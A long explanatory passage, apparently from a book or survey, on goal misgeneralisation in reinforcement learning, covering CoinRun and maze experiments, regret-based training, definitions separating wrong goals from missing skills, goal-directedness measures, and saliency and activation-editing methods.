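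A language model can help draw up the list. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the maze game with samples of an agent's routes, and asked how the training might fail to produce the right goal. In 80% of queries, the response included the problem that nothing in training distinguished the cheese from its location. This is encouraging, but the prompt gave a strong hint by naming goal generalisation as the concern, and GPT-4's training data may have included the maze experiment, which Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. The responses also listed other possible flaws, which the researchers left aside. Someone still has to decide which suggestions to test, and can't tell from the list alone whether it is complete.

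Nait El Barj and Sautory then tried using GPT-4's judgement to fix the problem. They ran their partly trained agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere, had GPT-4 compare pairs of routes, and fitted a new reward function to its preferences. The agent finished training in the original mazes, with this function replacing the old reward. It did better than an ordinary agent when the cheese's position in training had varied over regions of size 2 to 7, or 9, but not when the cheese had always been in the corner. In those mazes every route to the corner also leads to the cheese, so a reward function that penalises ignoring the cheese can't correct the agent unless training also includes mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

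### A few unusual levels in training

Even a few training levels in which the goal and the proxy lead to different actions can help an agent learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents and varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. When that share was just 2%, the agents ran past the coin far less often in the test, and increasing the share reduced this further. They also recorded how often agents died or got stuck, to distinguish a change in skill from a change in goal.

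About 2,000 of the 100,000 training levels (2%) had a randomly placed coin. An agent that ignored the coin would have lost less than 2% of its possible reward, because it would have hit some of those coins by accident. This small incentive was enough to change what the agents did.

The added variety in training doesn't have to match the test. Shah and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent with the coin placed at random within the last 20% of the level, and it then collected coins placed anywhere in the level. This is stronger evidence of generalisation than the 2% result, because the agent had never trained with a coin in the first 80% of a level. Varying the coin's position near the end was apparently enough to make the coin a better guide to reward than the end of the level. But such a narrow range may not be enough in other games, since the agent in Maze I kept going to the corner.

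A 2% share is not a safe minimum either, since Langosco and colleagues did not try smaller ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels, where following the proxy can reduce the agent's reward, from 0.001% to 10% in three small maze games of their own. The corner game is based on Maze I and the key game on Keys and Chests. In the dish game, a mouse has to reach cheese that usually lies on a dish, and the proxy is reaching the dish. With ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, agents followed the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the mixture in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game.

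These thresholds depend on the game and on how it is represented in the agent's input. In the dish game, the input is a stack of grids, each marking where one kind of thing is. The researchers gave the cheese one grid and repeated the dish on six, deliberately making the dish easier to learn about. When the dish also had only one grid, ordinary training was fairly resistant to the failure, even with few distinguishing levels. Adding more dish grids made it much more susceptible. So a designer can't apply a percentage from one game to another, or even to the same game with a different input.

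### Choosing training levels by regret

If distinguishing levels are rare, one option is to search for them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this with regret, the difference between the best score possible on a level and the score the agent actually gets. In the notation used earlier, the regret of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ is

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

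Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest average score over a fixed mixture of levels. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\theta}G^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

In the corridor example, ignoring the discount for later rewards, the policy "right until the wall" has a regret of 0 when the coin is at the right-hand end and 1 when the coin starts behind the agent. If the coin rarely starts behind the agent, the policy's average regret is tiny, but its largest regret is still 1. An adversary that picks the level with the most regret would keep picking corridors with the coin behind the agent until the agent learned to turn round.

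Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose largest regret is within some margin of the smallest achievable will also score within that margin of the optimum on any mixture of the available levels. A policy that loses more reward than that by following a proxy can't meet this condition. Nobody has to identify the proxy in advance, but the available levels must include some where the goal and the proxy lead to different actions, the reward must be correct on those levels, and an adversary must find the levels where the policy's regret is largest. If the adversary finds them only approximately, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the error. This version of the proof also assumes that the agent can see the whole level.

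Real adversaries use cruder methods. One method, prioritised level replay, trains the agent on levels from a store, which held 4,096 levels in these experiments. It repeatedly draws new levels from the ordinary generator, estimates the agent's regret on them, and keeps those with the highest estimates. A second method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the levels in use, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the edited versions if their regret is high. In the main experiments, these edits could produce more distinguishing levels from those already in the store, but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

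Both methods require the best possible score on each level, which is normally unknown. The practical estimate is the highest score the agent has achieved on that level. For comparison, the researchers also computed the exact value, which is feasible for such small mazes.

In the corner game, every regret-based method produced agents that went to the cheese when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the mixture, a share at which ordinary training failed. Some methods also succeeded at smaller shares. The most robust combination, ACCEL with exact scores, performed well in all three games at every nonzero share tested. In the dish game, most regret-based methods prevented the failure better in 200 million training steps than ordinary training did in 1,500 million. These counts exclude the extra play used to search for levels, and the regret-based runs took about twice as long as ordinary ones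 for the same number of training steps.

To check that the low scores came from following the proxy, the researchers also measured how well the agents achieved the proxy, which had never been used as a reward. Agents that missed the cheese were reaching the corner or the dish, and they still did well on ordinary levels.

### Where the search fails

Level replay can keep only levels that the generator produces. As levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy became rarer, the methods found fewer of them, and all but the most robust combination eventually failed. When the mixture contained none, neither method could find any. A variant of ACCEL still succeeded in that case because its edits could move the cheese anywhere in the maze, but someone had to include that move among the permitted edits. Designers therefore still have to decide which features of a level can vary, although they no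 longer have to name the proxy or mark the levels that expose it.

Poor estimates of regret caused a different failure in the key game. Ordinary levels had three keys and ten chests, while distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests. With so few chests, an agent was unlikely to reach a high score by chance. Its best score so far was well below the maximum possible, so its estimated regret was too low, and the method passed over the distinguishing levels, which were the ones most needed for training. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse in this game than ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels.

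Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one layout from the corner game and tested agents with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Agents trained with the stronger methods succeeded in more positions, but some of them still failed when the cheese was in particular places. An average over random mazes could easily hide these failures.

Searching for the levels with the lowest scores is a poor substitute for searching for those with the highest regret. In the corner game, it filled the store with mazes whose walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. For most mixtures, about 80% of the stored mazes were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the ordinary ones. No policy can score on an unsolvable maze, so the agent learns nothing from it. The agent's regret there is zero, so a regret-based search soon discards the maze.

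### When the test becomes training

The remedies described so far have the drawback of changing what the test measures. Moving the coin tests whether an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level will seek it elsewhere. Once 2% of the training levels place the coin at random, the agent has practised this, and the same test becomes an ordinary held-out test on new levels of a familiar kind. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise tested their agents on levels from the same generator that supplied the training levels on which the goal and the proxy lead to different actions. The high scores are good evidence that the agents will act as intended on such levels, and this is the right test for a designer who only needs reliable behaviour there. But the scores don't show whether training on ordinary levels alone would lead an agent to the intended goal.

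To test that again, the experimenter needs a shift that training did not include, such as the yellow ball suggested earlier for the corridor. If the agent goes for the ball and the designers add yellow balls to the training levels, the yellow ball no longer works as a test either, because it is now part of training.

Armstrong and colleagues' claim to have solved the CoinRun problem raises the same question. They used ACE, a proprietary algorithm from Armstrong's company, Aligned AI. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, and ACE compared the agent's observations there with the original training levels. This produced two candidate goals, roughly "reach the right-hand end" and "get the coin". A person looked at a picture illustrating each goal and chose the second. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the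 chosen goal as its reward.

The ACE agent trained on the goal a person chose collected the coin in 71.70% of the test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. Without the human choice, an agent trained to pursue both candidate goals reached 65.42%. These are the company's own figures. Even the best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, but the improvement is still substantial compared with the crude policy's 55.50%, and ACE identified the coin as a candidate goal without any reward from the new levels. However, the standard agent had never seen a moved coin before its test, while the ACE agent had explored levels with moved coins and then trained on them. Its score therefore measures how well it can adapt to a shift it has already encountered when a person specifies the intended goal.

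## Telling a wrong goal from a missing skill

A low score on shifted levels doesn't show whether the agent lost its skill or pursued the wrong goal. In CoinRun, anyone watching the agent could tell which had happened. Many failures are less clear, and in 2022 two teams proposed definitions that distinguish the two cases more precisely. Langosco and colleagues compare the agent's path with the one a goal-seeking agent would take. For a failure to count as a wrong goal, Shah and colleagues also require that the agent was capable of doing what its designers wanted.

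### Goal-seekers and reflexes

Langosco and colleagues took their method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which turns an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett into a calculation. Dennett observed that people can predict a system from its mechanism or by treating it as a rational being with beliefs and desires, and that each approach works better for some systems. Orseau and colleagues separate "devices", described by a rule from inputs to outputs ("when there is a wall in front, turn right"), from "agents", described by what they try to achieve. Here "agent" already means any trained program, so "goal-seeker" is a clearer name for the second kind.

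A system counts as having a goal if describing it by a goal predicts its behaviour better than describing its mechanism. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

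Let $\tau$ be the path the agent took. Langosco and colleagues compute how probable that path is under a weighted average of goal-seekers, one for each candidate reward function $R$, and under a weighted average of devices $d$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The weights $\eta$ are priors, meaning how plausible the researcher considers each candidate before seeing the path. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its paths in the test environment. The same ingredients give a posterior, an updated set of weights, over the goals it might be pursuing:

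$$\eta_{\text{agt}}(R\mid\tau)\propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R).$$

The goal-seekers in the calculation can make mistakes. Each makes a best move towards its goal with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other move otherwise, and the calculation averages over every $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. Suppose a path has 20 steps, and each step is the only best move of the four available. A goal-seeker with the right goal then produces the path with probability 1/21. If 400 squares are equally likely to be the goal, the average probability over all goal-seekers is still at least 1/8,400. An agent moving at random would produce the path about once in a trillion tries.

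Taken literally, the definition can include an agent that has the right goal. If a wall blocks off the cheese and the agent tries its best to reach it, its reward is low and its path may well look goal-directed. In their informal version, Langosco and colleagues do say that the agent appears to optimise a *different* reward, so a tester should check the posterior as well as the inequality.

### A check with known answers

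To test the calculation, Langosco and colleagues generated four types of path in a 20-by-20 grid, each from a random starting square. The table gives negative logarithms, so a lower number means a more probable path.

| Type of path | How the researchers generated it | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of a goal-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Shortest route to the usual goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
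| Goal misgeneralisation | Shortest route to the usual place, though the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Random moves for 50 steps, unless it meets the memorised route, which it then follows | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | Shortest route to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The last column is $p_{\text{agt}}/(p_{\text{agt}}+p_{\text{dev}})$, which gives the two averages equal prior weight. The misgeneralising path is about eight million times more likely under the goal-seekers than under the devices. Neither explains the capability failure well, because random moves are hard to predict, but the devices do slightly better. The misgeneralising and robust paths both score 0.9999, and only the test reward distinguishes them.

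The paths were easy to classify because they came from scripts and were either perfectly direct or mostly random. The check therefore shows that the formula sorts clear examples correctly, but it is little evidence of how the formula would handle an ordinary trained network. The devices were also a weak comparison, because each could see only what kind of cell lay in front of it and so could not store a list of moves. An agent that replayed a memorised route from its old starting point would probably be classified as a goal-seeker.

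### Could the agent have done it?

Shah and colleagues also require that, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities the intended goal needs and behaves in a way that is consistent with some other goal but not with the intended one. They count a model as capable of a task if it can quickly be tuned to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. They call this definition provisional.

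The two definitions give different results for some agents. Suppose the cheese in a maze game is behind a kind of door the agent has never learned to open, and the agent runs to its usual corner instead. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this is goal misgeneralisation, because the reward is low and the path is goal-directed. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it is a capability failure, because the agent couldn't have reached the cheese. Shah and colleagues' definition is more useful for choosing a remedy, since moving the cheese around in training won't help much until the agent can open doors. Its extra condition, that the agent must be capable of reaching the cheese, makes no difference when predicting where the agent will go.

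In a toy example from Shah and colleagues, tuning means changing the weights that an assistant uses to book flights. The assistant weighs cost, number of stops and whether the flight is at night. Its learned weights of 1, −5 and 2 fit its user Alice's past choices, but they favour expensive flights and night flights, which she dislikes. Setting the weights to −1, −5 and −3 produces the intended behaviour, so the assistant is capable of it. It isn't capable of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because no setting of the weights expresses that preference.

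A neural network has no separate setting for its goal, so a tester would have to retrain it briefly. The tester could copy the maze agent that runs to the corner and train the copy for a short time, using the correct reward, on mazes with the cheese elsewhere. They would also train a new network from scratch in the same way. If the copy finds the cheese reliably long before the new network does, it probably had most of the skill before retraining.

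This takes more work than watching the agent, because it needs two extra training runs and a reward that is correct on the shifted levels, which designers may not have outside games. Nobody has set a threshold for what counts as learning "quickly". Retraining may also teach the copy the skill being tested for, and the copy may learn faster only because it already recognises walls and corridors. If it learns slowly, the tester may have chosen a poor training method. For their own examples, Shah and colleagues required the model to visibly keep some capabilities in the new setting. Checking this takes less work and is fairly convincing for an agent that dodges every obstacle.

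Testing for a skill by quick retraining might even give a positive result for an agent that had plainly lost the skill. For example, the sphere-visiting agent that got stuck near the top of the map with its view upside down might recover after a little practice. Its failure would still not count as goal misgeneralisation unless "stay near the top" counted as its goal. Shah and colleagues require a non-trivial task on which the model scores close to the best possible, which should exclude such goals.

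*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur, but it assumes the agent's skill instead of measuring it. The agent in the proof can pursue the unintended goal in every situation and has a correct model of the world, so a lack of skill or knowledge can't explain its failure. These assumptions are reasonable in a proof, but a tester has to show that they hold.

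### An agent that half-heads for the wrong object

A maze agent that should reach a red line might instead drift towards a yellow gem. In a hypothetical run of 40 moves, 20 are the best available for reaching the gem, while random movement would make about 10 such moves. For simplicity, this example assumes that exactly one of four moves is best at each step, that random movement is the only baseline, and that the path fits every other candidate goal no better than chance.

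With four equally likely candidate goals, the probability that the path came from a goal-seeker is 0.94. With 400 candidates it is 0.24. Langosco and colleagues' definition therefore calls the same path goal misgeneralisation in one analysis and not in the other, purely because of how many goals the researcher thought possible. The posterior changes too: the gem's share of the goal-seeking explanations falls from 99% to 48%. (In a real grid, squares next to the gem would fit almost as well as the gem itself, which would soften the drop.)

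Orseau and colleagues ran a calculation of this sort with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. One path took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. The goal-seeking models still explained this path about 100,000 times better than the device models did, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. An agent can therefore be quite inefficient and still count as goal-directed by this method.

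Shah and colleagues' definition is stricter about competence. Behaviour is consistent with a goal only if the agent performs that task *well*, and an agent that wastes half its moves on the way to the gem probably doesn't. If brief retraining shows that it could have reached the red line, it doesn't lack the needed capability, so the case counts as neither a wrong goal nor a missing skill. For an agent like this, I think reporting how strongly its path favours the gem and how fast it learns to reach the line is more informative than choosing one of the two labels.

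### Priors, scale and systems that fit neither label

The dependence on priors also appears outside invented examples. In another of Orseau and colleagues' paths, the system headed for one balloon and then turned back towards another. If goal-seekers had to keep a single goal, the devices explained the path far better. When the researchers allowed goals to change, with changes becoming less likely over time, the goal-seekers explained it better, by an even wider margin.

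Orseau and colleagues accept this, since they define agency as relative to an observer with particular background knowledge. They also describe an ideal prior that covers every computable device and gives shorter programs more weight. With this prior, the observer's initial bias fades as the path gets longer. But nobody can compute the prior, and it creates another problem. The devices it covers include an interpreter that can run any goal-seeker's description, so describing a goal-seeker as a device lengthens the description by at most a fixed amount. Penalising slow programs weakens this effect.

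Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. In a small grid, a computer can work out the best move towards every square. For a game like CoinRun, they mention training agents on each candidate reward as one option, then seeing how often those agents produce the observed path, but they say this is intractable in practice.

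They also concede that some systems, such as groups of several agents, don't fit naturally into either category. Simple proxies are hard to classify too. Orseau and colleagues' method classed a system that turned whenever it met a wall as almost certainly a device. An agent that moves right along an empty corridor until it reaches the wall follows an equally simple reflex, so the method might class it as a device as well, although it shows a simpler version of the CoinRun agent's behaviour. Obstacles in the corridor would make the reflex harder to write down and the goal easier to see.

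### Later measures

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the two labels with a score. For a candidate goal $U$, they construct a family of policies $\Pi_U$ that covers every level of success at $U$ and is otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the best-fitting member predicts the agent's actions than a uniform guess does:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\left(\log\pi'(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right],$$

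where $a_t$ is the action taken in state $s_t$ and $|A|$ is the number of available actions. In their example, a mouse chooses between left and right, with cheese on one side. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. So does a mouse that always runs away from it, and a tester has to check the direction separately.

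On a shifted level, a tester can compute the score for both the intended goal and a suspected proxy. A high score for the proxy alone points to a wrong goal. Low scores for both may mean a missing skill or a goal that nobody suspected. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness need not mean its absence. Using a program to search for the best-fitting goal can also give misleading results. In a small gridworld with several adjacent goal squares, the best policy went to the nearest ones, so only those appeared to be its goal. The method also requires running other policies in the environment and may be intractable for large problems.

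*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) instead uses the ratio of a policy's probability under one way of sampling policies to its probability under another. Trained classifiers approximate this ratio in settings from toy problems to fine-tuned language models. There is no agreed ground truth to check the classifiers against, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

Neither score measures the agent's skill separately. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, do this by testing the parts of a task on their own. They then predict how well the model would do on the whole task if it used all its skill, and define

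$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual score}-\text{random score}}{\text{predicted full-skill score}-\text{random score}}.$$

If random choices would give a tower of 15 cm, full use of the model's skill would give 17 cm, and the model builds one of 16 cm, its goal-directedness (GD) is 0.5. A model with little skill can still score 1 if it uses all the skill it has.

In one task, models had to build the tallest two-block tower using noisy height measurements, which they could repeat. Every model measured each block significantly fewer times in the larger tasks than when its only task was to estimate one block's height. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. The models were all from spring 2025 or earlier. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks, and telling a model to "really go for it" helped only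 somewhat.

This check of skill takes less effort than retraining and leaves the model unchanged. It works only for tasks that divide naturally into parts, and it assumes that the model understands how the parts fit together. It also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A low GD shows that the model left some skill unused, but Everitt and colleagues note that the model might have been pursuing a goal from its training, such as finishing promptly.

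In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a specific rival goal, collecting the key to a locked door. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, move through grids described in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the now useless key in 17%, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The 75% should be compared with a chance level, because some wrong moves will approach the key by accident.

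Another of their tests had two equally short routes, with a key on only one. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key. With 100 pairs of runs, that difference could be chance. The model clearly had the skill to reach the goal and usually used it, so neither "wrong goal" nor "missing skill" describes it well. The key seems to have influenced which route it took and which mistakes it made.

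## Finding out which feature of a situation the agent follows

When an agent competently goes to the wrong place, a controlled experiment can help researchers find out what it is responding to. They take a situation the agent handles well, change only one feature, and compare what the agent does in the two versions. Many policies choose actions partly at random, so researchers need to run each version several times. Arghal and colleagues ran this kind of experiment when they gave a language model matching grids with and without a key. With language models, researchers can also change what the model believes about its situation.

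Results from removing one feature at a time are easy to misread. Suppose an agent trained in the corridor, where the coin always lay beside the right-hand wall, still walks to the far end when only the coin is missing and when only the wall is missing. The agent may be heading for whichever of the two it can see, or it may be using neither. Only removing both at once would distinguish these explanations.

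A change in behaviour can mislead too. If the agent stops walking when the wall turns blue, the colour clearly affects it, but that doesn't mean it was heading for a wall of the old colour. It may be unable to cope with an unfamiliar picture. Researchers have better evidence that an agent is pursuing a feature if the agent goes to that feature wherever they put it.

### One filled line in Amidar

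An early statement of this method came from Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to test a finished agent without knowing what it had met in training, so they sorted the possible states of a game by whether the agent could get to them. (A state is the complete situation at one moment, such as where the player and its enemies are.)

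| Kind of state | How the agent could get there from the usual start | Name for good performance there |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | By following its own policy | Repetition |
| Off-policy | Only by making moves its own policy would not make | Interpolation |
| Unreachable | By no sequence of moves, although the state is valid under the game's rules | Extrapolation |

These names refer to what the agent can reach, unlike Kirk and colleagues' use of similar words for the range of settings such as friction and gravity. For a state $s$, let $v_\pi(s)$ be the reward the agent can expect to earn from there on, $\hat{v}(s)$ its network's own estimate of that reward, and $v^*(s)$ the most that any policy could expect. An agent has high repetition performance if, in every on-policy state,

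$$|\hat{v}(s)-v_\pi(s)|<\delta\quad\text{and}\quad v^*(s)-v_\pi(s)<\beta,$$

where $\delta$ and $\beta$ are small. The agent must both play nearly as well as possible and predict its reward accurately. Interpolation and extrapolation require the same in the other two kinds of state, whatever action the agent takes first.

Witty and colleagues use a small grid to show why unreachable states matter. Every move takes the agent one column to the right, so it can never reach the top-left corner from its usual start, although the corner is a valid starting point. An agent that only stores a table of the value of each move could visit every reachable square during training and then do well at both repetition and interpolation. Few people would say it had generalised, and starting it in the corner would show that it had not. An unreachable state is also certain to be new to the agent, whereas an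 off-policy state may have come up in training without the tester knowing.

To create such states, they rebuilt the Atari game Amidar so that they could set its contents directly. The player moves along a grid of 88 line segments and earns reward the first time it covers each one, which the game then marks as filled. Five enemies patrol the grid, and touching one ends the episode. The original game always begins the same way. In the most striking example, the researchers filled in one segment before play began and changed nothing else. The agent was at least as close to finishing the level as before, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude.

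A lower score could also mean that the change made the game harder. To check this, the researchers trained separate agents under each type of change and compared their average reward with that of the ordinary agent.

| Change made before play | Reward of agents trained with the change, as a share of the ordinary agent's |
|---|---|
| One vertical line segment added | 94% |
| Player started at a random place | 90% |
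| One to four segments already filled | 77% |
| One enemy moved 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

The ordinary agent did worst with filled segments and random starting places. It mostly stood still and often died without covering any segments. Agents trained for those conditions earned 77% and 90%, so difficulty can't explain most of the loss. The 14% for removed enemies is odd because fewer enemies should make the game easier, so the comparison isn't much help for that change.

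Standing still is a capability failure by the definitions in the previous section. The experiment shows that the agent depended on details of the opening position, but not that it pursued a different goal. Evidence from inside the network fits this reading. In the conditions where the agent did worst, its last layer's activity was furthest from anything seen in training. The network also overestimated future reward in off-policy and unreachable states, so its predictions would not have helped anyone detect the failure.

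Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that an even less relevant feature, the score displayed on the screen, affected how an Amidar agent played. They changed the displayed score, for example by resetting it to zero every few steps or replacing it with random numbers, but left the enemies and the grid alone. The agent earned less reward, usually because it died sooner. Amidar plays out the same way every time, so the score can show how far the game has progressed. One of their hypotheses was that the agent had learned to use the score to look up its next move.

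### More varied training

The Amidar agents began every training episode from the same position, so their brittleness is weak evidence about agents with broader training. In 2018, Witty and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown deep reinforcement learning producing policies that generalise well from raw pixels. The CoinRun results described earlier soon provided such a demonstration. Weltevrede and colleagues treat all Procgen test levels as unreachable from the training levels, and by that standard the best of those CoinRun agents extrapolated very well.

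More varied experience helped even within Amidar. Agents that took 50 random actions at the start of each training episode earned almost twice as much as the ordinary agent in the altered games. In the games with a displaced enemy, they performed nearly as well as the agents trained specifically for that change. Training for longer improved performance in the ordinary game but slightly reduced it in the altered ones.

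Weltevrede and colleagues used a single-feature test to explain why random early moves might have this effect. Their agent had to reach the centre of a cross-shaped grid from the end of one of its arms. In each of four training tasks, it started on a different arm and the background had a different colour. On the direct routes, an agent could therefore do well by using the colour instead of its position. When the researchers changed only the background to a new colour, an agent with ordinary training did not reliably reach the centre. Another agent began each training episode with up to eight random moves, which took it to other arms under the same colour. It learned more slowly but did significantly better with new colours.

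The approach was less successful in larger games. On Procgen, a version with up to 200 exploratory steps made no significant difference in 11 of the 16 games, seemed to help in three and seemed to hurt slightly in two. The researchers suspect that the exploration wasn't good enough to find usefully different starting points.

### Through the end wall

The CoinRun agent that ran past moved coins may have learned either to move right or to go to the end wall, since both lead to the same behaviour when the wall is solid. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by making the wall permeable. An agent that had learned to go to the wall should stop there, or turn back after passing through. Their agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. If these trials were independent, an agent that stopped at the wall more than about 3% of the time would be unlikely to produce this result.

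This result favours "move right" over "approach the wall", but not conclusively. In training, touching the coin beside the wall ended the level, so the agent never had to learn to stop. An agent that had learned to approach the wall might therefore keep going through it. Starting the agent on the far side would be a useful further test, because approaching the wall would then mean moving left.

The permeable wall also exposed a mismatch between two parts of the agent, the actor and the critic. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's predictions to judge whether the actor's choices turned out better or worse than expected. After training, the actor can choose actions without the critic.

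Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's predictions on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the prediction peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. The agent then walked through the wall, away from the position with the highest prediction.

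Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have expected the agent to stop at the wall. The critic's output also did not reflect the small influence that seeing the coin seemed to have on this agent's behaviour in the earlier tests. The researchers point out that a more worrying mismatch is also possible, in which the critic values the intended goal correctly while the actor pursues something else.

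### Heatmaps and the coin

Results from a different CoinRun network seemed at first to suggest the opposite. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained the network for about two billion time steps, after which it failed only about one level in 200. They then studied its value estimate, which in CoinRun is roughly the predicted chance of completing the level. They used attribution, which divides a network's output among the features that contributed to it. Buzzsaws and enemies generally lowered the estimate, and coins raised it. Once, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because the coin detector responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall.

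It would be natural to conclude that this agent was after the coin. Yet when the team behind the moved-coin experiments ran the same published network on their altered levels, it went to the end and ignored any coin it didn't happen to run into. (This was not a clean single-feature change. The altered levels came from the Procgen version of the game, which lacks the squares showing the agent's speed that this network had trained with.)

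The two findings are compatible, partly because a value estimate is not a policy. The training levels also allow more than one way of dividing credit between the coin and the wall because, as Hilton and colleagues note, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, and the total would be the same on every training level. If the coin appeared by itself, the estimate would rise by 1 point in the first case and 3 in the second. Looking inside the network therefore doesn't remove underspecification, and researchers still need levels where the coin and the wall appear separately.

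Atrey and colleagues warn more generally about saliency maps, heatmaps showing the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. They collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that used these maps as evidence. Only three claims had further or more direct experimental support. Some of the 46 were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

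The researchers restated each claim as a prediction and then changed the game to test it. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a well-known account holds that agents learn to aim for a tunnel through the wall of bricks. One agent's saliency map highlighted the area around such a tunnel. If the agent was tracking tunnels, the highlighted area should have moved with the tunnel when the researchers shifted or mirrored the bricks, but the pattern differed depending on where the tunnel was on the screen. In Amidar, enemies near the player seemed to stand out more on the maps. Over 1,000 frames, the researchers found no meaningful relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency, and moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect.

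The displayed score is the clearest example of saliency maps missing something important. The score was bright on the maps whether or not the researchers interfered with it, and its brightness followed nearly the same course in every condition, even though the agent's reward fell by different amounts. The maps were a good reason to investigate the score, but they could not show how the agent used it. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are for exploration and that explaining an agent's behaviour requires experiments.

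The usual way of making a saliency map already intervenes on the picture by blurring or masking part of it. This can produce an image the game would never display, and the network's response to such an image may mean very little. Changing the game's state avoids this problem, but it risks what Atrey and colleagues call a fat-hand intervention, one that accidentally changes something else relevant. For instance, moving a coin away from the end wall puts a coin in a new place and also leaves the wall without one.

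*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, to five kinds of agent in CoinRun to examine more than their performance scores. The coin and the end wall appear together on ordinary levels, so a bright patch on the coin would not show which of them the agent was trying to reach. The same uncertainty applied to Hilton and colleagues' network.

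### Changing a feature inside the network

Researchers can also change how the network represents a feature of the game, without changing the game itself. The logic is the same as before, and they still have to measure the effect by watching what the agent does.

Hilton and colleagues used this approach to check their account of how the network detects hazards. They had identified a direction $v$ in one layer's activity that corresponded to buzzsaws. They then multiplied the weights of the next layer by

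$$P = I-\frac{vv^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert v\rVert^2},$$

which removes whatever part of the activity lies along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. If the direction really was how the network detected buzzsaws, the edited agent should run into them and otherwise play as before. The researchers made a similar edit for enemies moving left and tested each network on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels failed, by cause.

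| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited against buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited against left-moving enemies | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

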